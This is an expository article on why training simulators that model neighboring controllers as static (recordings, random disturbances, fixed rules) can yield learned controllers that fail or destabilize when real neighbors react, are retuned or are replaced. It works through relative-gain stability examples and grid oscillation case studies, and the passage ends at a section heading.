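# The static-neighbor assumption in training simulators for learned controllers

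## What does it mean for a simulator to treat a neighboring controller as static?

Engineers make the static-neighbor assumption when they train an automatic controller in a simulator that represents neighboring controllers with something that stays the same throughout training, usually a recording, a random process or a simple rule. Many controllers now learn in simulators before working on roads, networks and markets that already contain other automatic controllers, such as self-driving cars, senders on the same network link, and trading programs. These real neighbors respond to a newcomer, get updates from their owners, and in some cases learn.

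### Two senders on one link

A controller is a device or program that monitors a system, which control engineers call the *plant*, and acts on it to bring it into a desired condition. A thermostat is the usual example. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) draws the standard arrangement as a loop. The controller takes in the plant's current state and a target and computes an action. The action changes the state, and the new state goes back into the controller as feedback.

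Suppose two computers send data through the same network link. The link carries a limited number of packets per second, and excess packets wait in a queue. When the two computers together send too much, the queue grows and packets arrive late. Once the queue is full, the link drops packets. Each computer runs a congestion controller, which decides how fast to send. Each controller can't observe the other, only the delay and loss of its own packets, which depend on how fast both computers send.

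Aurora, a congestion controller from 2019, is a *learned controller*, meaning that its rule came from training rather than being written by hand. *Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026), a student course report, rebuilt it. At each step, the rebuilt controller receives three measurements of delay and delivery for each of the last ten short intervals, 30 numbers in all. It then raises or lowers its sending rate by at most about 2.5 percent. The *policy* is the rule that turns the 30 numbers into a rate change, and here it is a small neural network. Each step also yields a *reward*, a score that adds 10 points per unit of throughput and subtracts 1,000 per unit of delay and 2,000 per unit of packet loss. *Reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

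Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. Mbrice and Liu gave Aurora 1.6 million steps of practice, which took about 20 minutes on one machine because the link was simulated by a program. Such a program, called a *training simulator*, computes how the system would respond to each action and what reward follows. *Emulation vs Simulation* (2026), a study of congestion control over satellite networks, gives the same reason for training this way, which is that simulation supplies large amounts of varied experience cheaply and faster than real time.

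Aurora trains alone on a simulated link, so any queue that grows during training is Aurora's own doing. On a shared link, the same growing delay can mean that a second sender has arrived. Mbrice and Liu point out that a controller trained this way responds to the signals of a shared queue as if it were still alone on the link. The second sender is a *neighbor*, another automated controller whose actions affect the system that the learned controller acts on. An obvious remedy is to add a second sender to the simulator, but the builder then has to decide how it should behave.

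### Three ways to hold a neighbor still

The simplest choice is a **recorded trace**. The builder logs a real sender's rates and plays them back, so the neighbor's action depends only on time. Driving researchers call this log replay or non-reactive simulation. The surrounding cars repeat their logged paths whatever the car in training does. A trace can also follow a made-up schedule. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) includes a simulated trader that sends an order of the same size at regular intervals until the session ends.

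With a **scripted disturbance**, the simulator draws the neighbor's action from a fixed probability distribution. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, train a market maker, a program that offers to buy and to sell the same asset at slightly different prices and earns the difference. Around it they place "noise traders", whose buy and sell orders arrive at random moments and at an average rate that has nothing to do with the state of the market. (Their cancellations do become more frequent as more orders wait, so even these traders are not perfectly blind.)

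A **fixed rule** makes the neighbor's action depend on the current state. The "tactical traders" in the same simulator compare the volume of waiting buy orders, V_b, with the volume of waiting sell orders, V_a, through the imbalance

I = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a).

These traders buy at a rate proportional to I when it is positive and sell when it is negative. The market maker's orders are part of the volumes that determine I, so these traders react to the market maker, but the constant of proportionality is fixed. Another group, the "strategic traders", follows a running average of past imbalance. They therefore have a memory, but their rule is still fixed if the running average is counted as part of the state.

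The builder's choice of static form affects the results. Cheridito and Weiss ran the same simple benchmark program, which always quotes 20 units at the best prices, in three markets where no trader learned. They measured how far the price moved in the program's favor in the 30 seconds after each trade. The average was 0.45 ticks with noise traders alone, a tick being the smallest price step. It fell to 0.26 when tactical traders were added, and to −0.06 when strategic traders were added as well, meaning the price moved slightly against the program on average.

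### Folding the neighbor into the environment

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) stress the key assumption that the process is *stationary*, meaning that its transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time.

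This description has no slot for a neighbor. The builder therefore hides the neighbor inside the transition function. Write b for the neighbor's action and q(b | s) for the probability that the neighbor takes action b in state s. Then

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b q(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the queue is half full and the learned controller speeds up. The queue overflows with probability 0.2 if the neighbor holds its rate and 0.8 if the neighbor speeds up too. If the neighbor holds its rate nine times out of ten, the overall overflow probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If the neighbor's owner then installs a setting that makes it speed up half the time, the probability rises to 0.5, even though the cable, the queue and the learned controller have not changed.

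So the environment is stationary only while q is constant. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that transition probabilities conditioned on every agent's actions, such as P(s′ | s, a, b) above, stay fixed even as policies change. If the other agents' actions are left out, the probabilities shift whenever another agent's policy does.

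All three static forms are special cases of q. A fixed rule is q(b | s) itself, and a scripted disturbance is q(b), which doesn't depend on the state. For a recorded trace, q depends on the clock, so the environment is stationary only if the state includes the clock and the choice of recording. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) treats traces and random disturbances together as an outside "input process", provided that it is independent of the learner's states and actions.

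While q is fixed, the sum is an ordinary transition function and, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note, single-agent learning methods suffice. These methods look for a *best response*, the policy with the highest expected return against that particular q. Once q changes, that policy is no longer guaranteed to be the best response, and the controller can perform worse even though its own policy is the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) expresses this as an inequality between the expected return of an unchanged policy before and after its neighbors update theirs. The controller's past experience also becomes less useful because, as *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it represents future interactions only in a stationary environment.

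How much does a small shift in q matter? Suau, He and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*, prove a limit for a close relative of the formula, in which neighbors reach the learner only through a few variables, such as whether a car is about to enter from the next intersection. If two versions of that influence differ by at most ξ (the absolute differences in probability, averaged over histories), then the expected total reward of any policy differs by at most

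R · H(H + 1)/2 · ξ,

where R is the largest possible reward per step and H is the number of steps left. With 20 steps, rewards of at most 1 and a shift of 0.01, the limit is 2.1, out of a total of at most 20. This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be far smaller. But the limit grows with the square of the horizon, so it offers little reassurance about long tasks.

### No reaction, and no change of rule

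A static neighbor can be wrong in two separate ways, and it is easy to run them together.

One is *missing reaction*, where the neighbor does not react to the learned controller within a single episode (one run of the simulation). For example, a recorded sender keeps transmitting at its logged rate while the learned controller floods the queue, although a real sender would probably have backed off. In the formula, the builder has dropped s from q(b | s).

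The other is *missing change of rule*. The neighbor reacts, perhaps very realistically, but follows the same rule in every episode. The builder has kept s but treated a sequence of rules q₁, q₂, q₃, … as a single rule q.

The field's vocabulary encourages confusion between a neighbor that doesn't react to the learner and one that follows a rule that never changes. In the "reactive" test mode of the driving benchmark nuPlan, for example, cars react to the learner, but they do so by a fixed hand-written rule. Conversely, a team that re-recorded traffic every week would capture changes in how neighbors drive, but the recorded cars would never brake for the learner.

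Real neighbors' rules change in three ways. In *adaptation*, the rule changes with the neighbor's experience, including its interactions with the learned controller. In *retuning*, the owner changes the rule's parameters. In *replacement*, a different controller takes over.

Owners routinely adjust or replace their controllers. In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its cars because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs traffic. According to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the recall was a software update. Other cars on the road then meet the same vehicles behaving differently, and an outsider can't easily tell whether Waymo adjusted some parameters or replaced a whole component. Electricity grids provide an example of replacement. Solar plants and batteries feed the grid through inverters, power-electronic devices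 with their own control software. According to *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid* (2026), each manufacturer uses its own control method and often changes it between models, so a grid with ten such plants may have ten different algorithms.

| Static form | Reaction within an episode | Retuning | Replacement | Adaptation to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
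| Recorded trace | Missing | Needs a new recording | Needs a new recording | Missing |
| Scripted disturbance | Missing | Needs a new distribution | Needs a new distribution | Missing |
| Fixed rule | Present | Needs new parameter values | Needs a new rule | Missing |

A fixed rule handles retuning better because the builder can vary a parameter without collecting data, provided the builder knows which parameter the owner is likely to change. It loses this advantage when the owner replaces the controller, because the new controller may not resemble the old rule at any setting. None of the three forms can capture adaptation. Even a recording of a neighbor that was adapting at the time shows it adapting to something other than the controller being trained.

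### Why builders accept the assumption

People who build simulators already know this. They mostly acknowledge it in their papers and still treat neighboring controllers as static, often for good reasons.

When a simulator replays recorded traffic, the surrounding cars do what real cars did, and no traffic model can be more faithful than that as long as the learned controller stays close to what the original driver did. Replay becomes less realistic when the controller deviates, because the recorded cars don't react to it. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), which trains a driving planner wholly on replay, therefore ends an episode when the car strays far from the recording. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) train a model that predicts and executes a car's path over six seconds, and they identify replay as the more consequential of their approximations.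 They tried letting the same model move the surrounding cars, but kept the recordings because the simulated cars largely reproduced the recorded paths and required more computation.

That experience seems fairly typical of the alternatives. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on a driving simulator, reports that most traffic models learned from driving logs ignore the learner's decisions or respond to them only to a limited degree, and that the response degrades over long runs. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the *DriveE2E* driving benchmark from 800 recorded scenes at 15 intersections in Beijing and chose replay for all other traffic. They argued that reactive models are still immature and can behave erratically at dense intersections, and that running one for every car would make large-scale testing impractical.

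*Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) describes training on historical data as common in trading but computationally demanding. Historical data also leave out the effect of the learner's own orders on the market. Simulating the market as a random process with fixed parameters is faster and takes less computation.

Static neighbors also make results repeatable. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calls reactive neighbors essential for training but still tests on replay. When neighbors in a test react, a bad score could come from either the driving model or the traffic model. However, a test that uses the same kind of neighbor as training cannot reveal that a policy depends on that kind of neighbor. *Emulation vs Simulation* similarly warns that, in congestion control, simulated training and test environments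 often closely resemble each other, and simulation then overestimates robustness.

Repeatability helps training, too. Mao and colleagues give the example of a program that assigns incoming jobs to two servers. A good decision looks bad if a burst of large jobs happens to follow it. They corrected for this by judging each decision against the result expected under the same sequence of arrivals. This cut the variance of the learning signal by a factor of 50, and the trained policy earned 33 percent more reward in testing. Their efficient method for learning the correction requires running the same sequence many times, but a neighbor that reacts to the learner's actions would produce a different sequence each time.

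Another reason to treat neighbors as static is that the learning algorithm needs a stationary environment. Suau and colleagues trained up to 100 traffic-light controllers, each in its own small simulator, with a learned predictor of the cars arriving from the rest of the city. The predictor stays fixed between updates, so each controller trains as if the rest of the city's behavior were not changing. The researchers describe the resulting learning signal as biased but consistent, and the consistency helped. Agents that all learned at once in a full simulation often got stuck with poor policies, while those trained in the small simulators improved steadily. Training 100 intersections took under 6 hours, compared with more than 10 days in the full simulation.

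How often the predictor needed updating depended on the task. With 25 traffic lights, it needed an update at least every million steps. With 25 warehouse robots, a predictor trained only at the start did as well as one updated every million steps, and updating it every 100,000 steps made the robots perform worse. These results are evidence for freezing neighbors during training. They are weaker evidence about deployment, because the neighbors were the team's own agents, which the team could observe and model again at any time.

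That is often impossible with other people's controllers, because the code is proprietary. In *Physics-Informed Learning of Proprietary Inverter Models for Grid Dynamic Studies*, Kwon, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) explain that inverter manufacturers often do not disclose their internal controls and parameters. They train a neural network, with some known physics built in, to imitate the hidden device. A good imitation reacts within an episode, but it is still a fixed rule that describes the inverter as it was when the engineers took their data.

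## How does a controller's stability change when a neighboring loop is closed, retuned or switched off?

Control engineers met this problem long before anyone trained controllers in simulators. A chemical plant has many feedback loops, each with its own controller for a valve or heater, and engineers often design each loop as if the others were static. A loop or plant is stable when errors die out rather than grow. Grosdidier (1986), in *Interaction Measures for Systems Under Decentralized Control*, points to many cases in which every loop is stable on its own but the plant becomes unstable once all the loops run together.

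A loop is *closed* when its controller acts on its measurements, and *open* when the controller is off and its output stays constant. An open neighboring loop is the simplest static neighbor, equivalent to replaying a recording of constant output. The arithmetic below applies whether a person or a training algorithm chose the controller's rule.

### How closing a neighbor's loop changes the gain

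Suppose a learned controller sets an input u1 to hold an output y1 at its target, while a neighbor sets u2 to hold y2. Each input also affects the other controller's output:

y1 = g11 u1 + g12 u2

y2 = g21 u1 + g22 u2

All four variables are deviations from normal operation, so both targets are zero. The g's are *gains*. For example, g12 is how much y1 changes when the neighbor raises u2 by one unit.

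If the neighbor holds u2 constant, raising u1 by one unit moves y1 by g11. In 1966 the engineer E. H. Bristol compared this with the opposite extreme, a neighbor so good that it keeps y2 exactly at zero. The textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives the derivation. Setting y2 = 0 in the second equation gives u2 = −(g21/g22) u1, and putting that into the first equation gives

y1 = (g11 − g12 g21/g22) u1.

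The extra term comes from a detour. The learned controller's action disturbs y2, the neighbor corrects the disturbance, and the correction spills back into y1. Bristol's *relative gain* is the gain with the neighbor's loop open divided by the gain with it closed:

λ = 1 / (1 − g12 g21/(g11 g22)).

When λ is close to 1, the gain is about the same whether the neighboring loop is open or closed. When λ is above 1, closing the neighboring loop lowers the gain because the neighbor's corrections partly cancel the learned controller's actions. The lecture slides *Multivariable control using single loops* call these "fighting loops", and the usual symptom is slow control.

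Relative gains between 0 and 1 are more dangerous, because the neighbor amplifies the learned controller's actions. *Multivariable Feedback Control* uses the example of a soft drink that is 20 percent sugar. One controller adjusts the sugar flow to hold the total flow at its target, while another adjusts the water flow to hold the sugar fraction. With the water constant, an extra gram of sugar per second raises the total flow by one gram per second. With the water controller running, the same change also adds four grams of water per second, so the total rises by five. The relative gain is 0.2, and a sugar controller tuned with constant water now overreacts fivefold.

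A negative λ means that the gain changes sign. A controller that pushed y1 the right way while the neighbor was off now pushes it the wrong way. The textbook chapter *Interaction* has an example with λ = −1, in which the neighbor corrects its error with an adjustable strength k2. The long-run gain from u1 to y1 is (1 − k2)/(1 + k2). It is 1 when the neighbor is off, a third when k2 is 0.5, zero when k2 is 1, and negative beyond that. As the neighbor's owner turns up k2, the other loop first becomes sluggish and then, above 1, unstable. (The chapter's text calls the system unstable at 0.8, but its own equations give a stable loop there, with a gain of 0.11.)

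### The neighbor's owner turns up one setting

A smaller example allows exact limits. Let

y1 = u1 + c u2 and y2 = c u1 + u2, with c = 0.8.

At each step, each controller subtracts a multiple of its own error from its input, so u1 becomes u1 − k1 y1 and u2 becomes u2 − k2 y2. Stability depends on the *loop gain*, which is how strongly the controller corrects an error multiplied by how strongly the system responds. For the learned controller next to a constant neighbor, the system's response is 1, so the loop gain is k1.

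If training holds the neighbor constant, each step multiplies the error in y1 by 1 − k1. Training that rewards small errors finds k1 = 1, which removes the error in one step. The loop is stable for any k1 between 0 and 2, and the neighbor, running alone, is stable over the same range of its own gain.

With both controllers running, the errors after one step are

(1 − k1) y1 − c k2 y2 and −c k1 y1 + (1 − k2) y2.

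Any pair of errors is a mix of two patterns, and each step multiplies each pattern by a fixed number m. Both values of m solve

(1 − m)² − (k1 + k2)(1 − m) + (1 − c²) k1 k2 = 0.

The system is stable if both lie between −1 and 1. As the gains rise, the trouble starts at m = −1, where an error flips its sign at every step and never shrinks. Putting m = −1 into the equation gives the boundary. With c = 0.8 and both gains positive and below 2, the controllers are stable together only if

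4 − 2k1 − 2k2 + 0.36 k1 k2 > 0.

When both gains are 1, the left side is 0.36 and the pair is stable. But the multipliers are 0.8 and −0.8, so an error takes 21 steps to fall below 1 percent of its initial size, compared with one step in training.

Now the neighbor's owner raises k2 from 1.0 to 1.3. The left side becomes 4 − 2 − 2.6 + 0.468 = −0.132, and one multiplier becomes −1.07. Errors in both outputs swing back and forth and double about every ten steps. With k1 = 1, the stability limit is k2 = 2/1.64, or about 1.22. The owner might well miss this when testing with the learned controller's loop open, because a neighbor with k2 = 1.3 then multiplies its error by −0.3 at each step and brings it below 1 percent in four steps.

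If the learned controller had used k1 = 0.5, the condition would be 3 − 1.82 k2 > 0, and k2 could rise to about 1.65. This range is wider, but the error would shrink more slowly. Next to a constant neighbor, the learned controller would need seven steps instead of one to bring its error below 1 percent. With a neighbor at k2 = 1, the pair would need 33 steps instead of 21. Training with a constant neighbor favors k1 = 1 over k1 = 0.5 because k1 = 1 is the best response to that neighbor.

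### Training next to a neighbor that later drops out

To see whether a more realistic neighbor in the simulator would have avoided this, suppose the builder replaces the constant neighbor with an excellent one. It corrects so often between the learned controller's steps that y2 always returns to zero before the next step. The gain from u1 to y1 is now 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.36 k1, so training gives k1 = 1/0.36, or about 2.78, which again removes the error in one step.

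Then the neighbor's owner switches it off for maintenance. The gain returns to 1, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2.78 = −1.78, so after five steps the error is about 18 times its original size. The system also becomes unstable if the neighbor stays on but slows down to one correction per step, because the left side of the stability condition becomes −1.56 − k2, which is negative for every positive k2.

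A fixed-rule neighbor can therefore cause the opposite mistake from a constant one. Training produced a gain with too little stability margin for an active neighbor when the neighbor was constant, and a gain that is safe only while the neighbor keeps working when the neighbor was excellent. The ratio of the two gains is exactly the relative gain, 2.78.

This ratio can be much larger. *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives steady-state gains for a distillation column (a tower that separates liquids by boiling) that yield a relative gain of 35.1. In the same idealized setting, a controller trained next to a perfect neighbor would learn a gain 35 times too high for working alone, and each step without the neighbor would multiply its error by about −34.

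Neighboring loops also drop out without anyone switching them off. When a valve is fully open, its controller can't open it any further, and the textbook notes that the loop is then effectively out of service. Grosdidier wants designers to aim for *failure tolerance*, meaning that the system stays stable when any number of loops fail and operators put their controllers in manual. Chemical plants need this because hardware fails repeatedly. He also wants each controller to be tunable independently of the others, because changing operating conditions require frequent adjustments. Training with a reliable neighbor rewards only good performance with all loops running, which doesn't guarantee either property.

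### Coupling that is too strong, and coupling that is weak enough

The number c measures how strongly each controller affects the other's output. If c rises to 1.2, the relative gain is 1/(1 − 1.44) = −2.27. The last term in the equation for m becomes −0.44 k1 k2, which is negative for any positive k1 and k2, so the two solutions for 1 − m have opposite signs. One value of m is therefore above 1, and the pair is unstable.

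Lowering the gains slows the instability but doesn't remove it. Errors grow by 20 percent per step with both gains at 1, and still by 2 percent with both at 0.1. Both controllers in the example have *integral action*, meaning that they keep adding corrections until the error is gone. Grosdidier notes that looser tuning can't cure this kind of instability in such controllers. Plant engineers would instead use u2 to control y1 and u1 to control y2. That is easy when one company owns both loops, but it is hard to imagine two competing firms swapping actuators.

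Weak coupling is the favorable case. The stability condition for c below 1 can also take the form

(2 − k1)(2 − k2) > c² k1 k2,

in which the coupling appears only as a square. Halving c cuts its effect to a quarter.

| Coupling c | Relative gain | Gain from u1 to y1 with a perfect neighbor | Stable range of k2 when k1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Below 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | Below 1.98 |
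| 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.91 | Below 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.75 | Below 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 0.36 | Below 1.22 |
| 1.2 | −2.27 | −0.44 | None |

At c = 0.1, the builder can treat the neighbor as constant and lose almost nothing. Grosdidier argues more generally that a designer can reasonably ignore the cross gains g12 and g21 if they are small compared with g11 and g22. *Interaction* adds that some industrial systems have thousands of loops and that engineers can often deal with them one at a time because the interaction is negligible. Its rule of thumb is to take special measures against interaction when the relative gain is outside the range from 0.67 to 1.5, which happens in the example once c exceeds about 0.58.

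The relative gain is also 1 when only one of the cross gains is zero, even if the other is large. Suppose the neighbor affects y1 but the learned controller has no effect on y2. The neighbor can still disturb the learned controller badly, but it can't destabilize it, because the learned controller's actions don't feed back through the neighbor. A recording can then validly replace the neighbor in training. A small trader in a huge market may be close to this case, but two senders of equal size on one link are not.

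Even weak coupling can make a system unstable if each controller has many neighbors. Suppose that all controllers use a gain of 1 and that each affects every other with c = 0.1. The strongest shared pattern then has a loop gain of 1 plus 0.1 for each neighbor, which must stay below 2. Eleven neighbors make the system unstable, although any two of these controllers would work together almost perfectly. Grosdidier warns that the relative gain makes it possible to tune controllers independently in systems with two loops, but not in larger ones.

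The strength of coupling also depends on how fast the changes are. Bristol defined the relative gain by comparing long-run effects, after everything has settled. *Multivariable Feedback Control* computes it at different frequencies for a pressurized vessel that separates liquid from gas. It is 1 for very slow and very fast changes but about 0.25 at an intermediate speed, so a slow test would have found no interaction. *Interaction* describes a system with a long-run relative gain of exactly 1 in which two controllers together achieve very fast control, but which becomes unstable if either loop is broken. A builder who wants to rely on weak coupling therefore has to check it at the speeds at which the controllers act.

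### Delay, limits and nonlinear policies

The two-loop example assumes that each controller responds to the current error, that its correction is always proportional to that error, and that inputs have no limits. Real systems violate all three assumptions.

Delay shrinks the stable range of k1. If the learned controller works from measurements that are one step old, the upper limit on k1 next to a constant neighbor falls from 2 to 1. The choice k1 = 1, which was ideal without delay, then produces an oscillation that never dies out. Controllers on network links always have some delay because feedback about a packet takes time to return.

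An input saturates when it reaches a limit it cannot go beyond. Saturation can take a neighboring loop out of service, as with the fully open valve. But it also stops errors from growing forever, so an unstable system may settle into a steady oscillation.

A nonlinear policy such as a neural network has no single k, because its response to a small change in error depends on the current state. The linear analysis therefore applies only near one operating point at a time. The rebuilt Aurora, for instance, caps each rate change, however large the delay is. A policy can therefore be stable next to a given neighbor in ordinary conditions and unstable in rare ones, and a test in ordinary conditions will not reveal the instability.

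### Oscillations on power grids

Power grids provide unusually good evidence because operators record voltages many times per second and can sometimes reverse a change to see whether the problem goes away.

ERCOT's *PMU Event Analysis Report* (2014) describes such a case in Texas. On the morning of January 10, 2014, engineers at ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, noticed an oscillation near a wind farm. It had begun at 6:15 the previous evening, at 3.3 cycles per second and about 1 kilovolt. Turning off the farm's automatic voltage regulator didn't help. Cutting the farm's output from 56 to 45 megawatts reduced the oscillation, and cutting it to 40 ended it. ERCOT then learned that someone had updated the settings of the farm's system controller on January 9. After the farm's operators reversed the update, the oscillation did not return, even above 50 megawatts.

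The timing and the reversal strongly suggest that the new settings caused the oscillation. But it appeared at only one sensor, so the retuned controller was probably interacting with the grid rather than with another controller. The same farm had also oscillated in October 2013, when a power line was out of service, and nobody had attributed that oscillation to the settings. This is consistent with loop gain becoming too high, which can happen when either the controller or the system around it changes.

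A case from Australia shows the effect of neighbors more directly. Starting in 2020, operators observed voltage oscillations at 17 cycles per second in the West Murray Zone, a remote area with many solar farms. The oscillations were small, at most 2.2 percent from peak to peak, but some began without any obvious disturbance. *Analysis of Sub-synchronous Oscillations in West Murray Zone Power System in Australia* (2025), a study by the grid operator AEMO with the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, traces them to three solar farms.

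The engineers first simulated each farm alone on a simplified grid, much as a builder might train a controller without neighbors. In weak sunlight, each farm tended to oscillate at 17 cycles per second, and the oscillations died out slowly. Each farm became unstable only on a much weaker grid than the real one, so this test could not explain the events.

They then put all three farms into a detailed model of the region. At the third farm's connection point, they injected small disturbances at many frequencies and measured how the rest of the grid responded, including the other two farms. Dividing the grid's impedance (its voltage response to a change in current) by the third farm's impedance gives the loop gain at each frequency. The neighbors' controllers change the grid's impedance and therefore the loop gain, just as closing the neighbor's loop changed the gain in the two-loop example.

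With the third farm in weak sunlight, the outcome depended on the other two. The oscillation died out when they ran in strong sunlight, and only barely died out when they were switched off. When they also ran in weak sunlight, it persisted. In that case, the grid without the third farm had a well-damped oscillation at 23 cycles per second, and connecting the third farm lowered the frequency to 17 and made the damping negative. In a simulation with the two neighbors switched off, the third farm would therefore have appeared stable.

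The third farm was still the main cause. AEMO found that the instability occurred only when that farm was operating in weak sunlight, while the other two farms made it better or worse. AEMO, the network company, the inverter manufacturer and the farm's owner updated the farm's controls, which removed its internal 17-cycle weakness. In the model, the three farms were then stable together in weak sunlight, and AEMO reports that the revised controls have worked as expected in the field. The engineers used sealed models from the manufacturers throughout. Measuring a neighbor's effect on the gain requires a model that behaves like the real device, but not the device's code.

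*Inverter-Based Resource (IBR), Oscillations, and Grid Reliability*, by Purcell, Wold and colleagues, describes a case from Virginia in which no single plant was at fault. In winter 2024, customers of the utility Dominion Energy reported flickering lights. Two solar plants were correcting the same voltage at the same time, and together they overcorrected. In the two-loop example, this is close to c = 1, where y1 and y2 are the same quantity and the voltage is stable only if k1 + k2 is below 2. If each controller alone would remove the whole error in one step, the two together would overshoot by the size of the original error at every step, and the oscillation would never die out.

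At the height of the event, the controllers of six solar plants and one conventional generator were responding to the swings. The utility's engineers found that each solar controller had been tuned independently, without accounting for nearby controllers, and for a better-connected grid than the one it was now connected to. Switching one plant from voltage control to another mode in effect opened one of the loops and ended the oscillation. A conference paper by the same team, *Case Study* (2024), lists two such multi-plant events that winter. The larger one lasted 70 minutes, with voltage swings of up to 10 percent that each took about 25 seconds.

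A manufacturer suggested lowering the gain of the voltage response. Purcell and colleagues consider this a stopgap, because the controller will need retuning whenever the grid's layout changes or someone builds another plant nearby. Each retuning requires technicians and engineers to visit the site with special test equipment.

Expanding an existing plant can have the same effect as adding a new neighbor. NERC's *Reliability Guideline* (2017), from the organization that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes a 450-megawatt wind plant in Oregon that oscillated at 14 cycles per second whenever its output exceeded about 85 percent of capacity. Engineers linked the start of the oscillations to when the plant's second and third groups of turbines were switched on. An upgrade of the voltage controls ended the oscillations in April 2014. The timing suggests that the added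 turbines interacted with the old ones, but NERC doesn't establish whether they did or whether the added turbines just had poor controls.

Simulations can miss such problems even when the builder includes every neighbor. In *Sub-synchronous oscillations in GB* (2024), ESO, then the British system operator, attributes a few of the grid's oscillations between 2021 and 2023 to interactions between controllers, and others to poor tuning or to faults in how inverters synchronize with the grid. ESO also found plants whose physical controllers had different settings from their models. A training simulator built from such a model would misrepresent the neighbor even before its owner retuned anything.

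## What does a policy learn when its neighbors never change?

In the two-loop example, training found a gain that suited the simulated neighbor but not a different one. The same happens with policies far more complicated than a single gain.

### A best response to one neighbor

Game researchers sometimes train a best response on purpose, to find an opponent's weaknesses. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, built Solly, a program that plays a reduced version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker about as well as elite human players. To measure how exploitable Solly was, they froze a copy and trained a small neural network to play only against it. The small network won 56 percent of 1,000 two-player hands. Elite humans won 52 percent, though over only 100 hands.

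The small network is good at beating one frozen copy of Solly, but that doesn't make it a great poker player. A training simulator with a static neighbor trains its policy the same way, usually without the builder intending it.

The reward doesn't show which of the patterns a policy learns will last. The half-full queue from earlier overflowed with probability 0.26 when the learned controller sped up. On a link with no neighbor, random faults could cause an overflow with the same probability. If the controller can't observe the neighbor, both links produce the same training data and therefore the same policy. But the probability is a lasting property of the equipment on the faulty link, while on the shared link it depends on how one neighbor behaves, which that neighbor's owner can change.

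*Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) describes the other agent's behavior with a separate parameter, κ, which might represent aggressiveness. A simulator with one static neighbor has only one value of κ, so training in it cannot show which parts of what the policy learns depend on that value.

### A worked example: cutting in

Suppose a self-driving car can cut in front of another car or wait for a larger gap. Cutting in pays 1 if the neighbor yields and −10 if it does not, while waiting pays 0.8. (The payoffs are invented.) If the neighbor yields with probability p, cutting in earns on average

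p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Cutting in earns 1 against a scripted neighbor that always yields, so it is the best response. That changes once the probability p that the neighbor yields falls below 10.8/11, or about 98.2 percent. At 95 percent, cutting in earns 0.45, and at 90 percent it earns −0.1. The trained policy is therefore wrong even for a driver who yields 19 times out of 20, whom most people would call very polite.

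Training does not reveal this. The policy earns the highest possible reward in every episode, and more training only makes it cut in more reliably.

The policy also never encounters a neighbor that refuses to yield. A human driver who sees that the other car isn't slowing down can brake and drop back. Suppose that dropping back turns the −10 into −0.5. A policy that had learned to do this would earn 1.5p − 0.5 by cutting in, which beats waiting when p is above about 87 percent. But the scripted neighbor always brakes, so the learner is never halfway into the gap with the other car still coming, and no reward has shaped what it does there. A neural network will still produce some action in that situation, and it may be a sensible one, but only by luck or because the situation resembles ones that occurred in training.

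### Neighbors that never make room, and neighbors that always do

A policy trained with a recording of a car that held its speed learns the opposite lesson. Cutting in front of that car always scores −10, so the policy learns to wait. If the real neighbor yields 99.5 percent of the time, waiting scores an average of 0.145 less per merge than cutting in. With these payoffs, waiting never scores more than 0.2 below the best choice, whereas cutting in can score 10.8 below it. For a single merge, it is therefore safer to wrongly assume that the neighbor never yields than that it always does. But a car that always waits may be useless in dense traffic, where larger gaps never come.

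A policy can't influence a neighbor that never reacts. Some actions, such as signaling, edging forward or slowing down to let someone in, are useful mainly because they change what others do. These actions gain nothing when the other cars are recordings, so training removes them if they take even a little extra time. The policy ends up responding to other cars without trying to influence them.

A policy trained beside a neighbor that always gives way learns to rely on others to prevent accidents. Many driving simulators move the surrounding cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that speeds a car up toward its desired speed and brakes it to keep its distance from the car ahead. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes such cars as predictable and cooperative, and warns that a policy trained among them can learn to exploit their regularities.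 By contrast, *nuPlan-R* (2025), a driving benchmark, shows a car using the same model that always forces its right of way at a junction and ignores the learner's car. The two descriptions are compatible because the formula considers only the car ahead. A policy trained in such traffic could learn that cars behind it always brake and that cars from the side never do.

The same dependence appears in computer security. In an experiment in *SoK* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for cyber defense, defenders trained against one fixed attack strategy did worse when the attacker switched to another. Defenders trained against a mixture of strategies held up better.

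### Swapping partners after training

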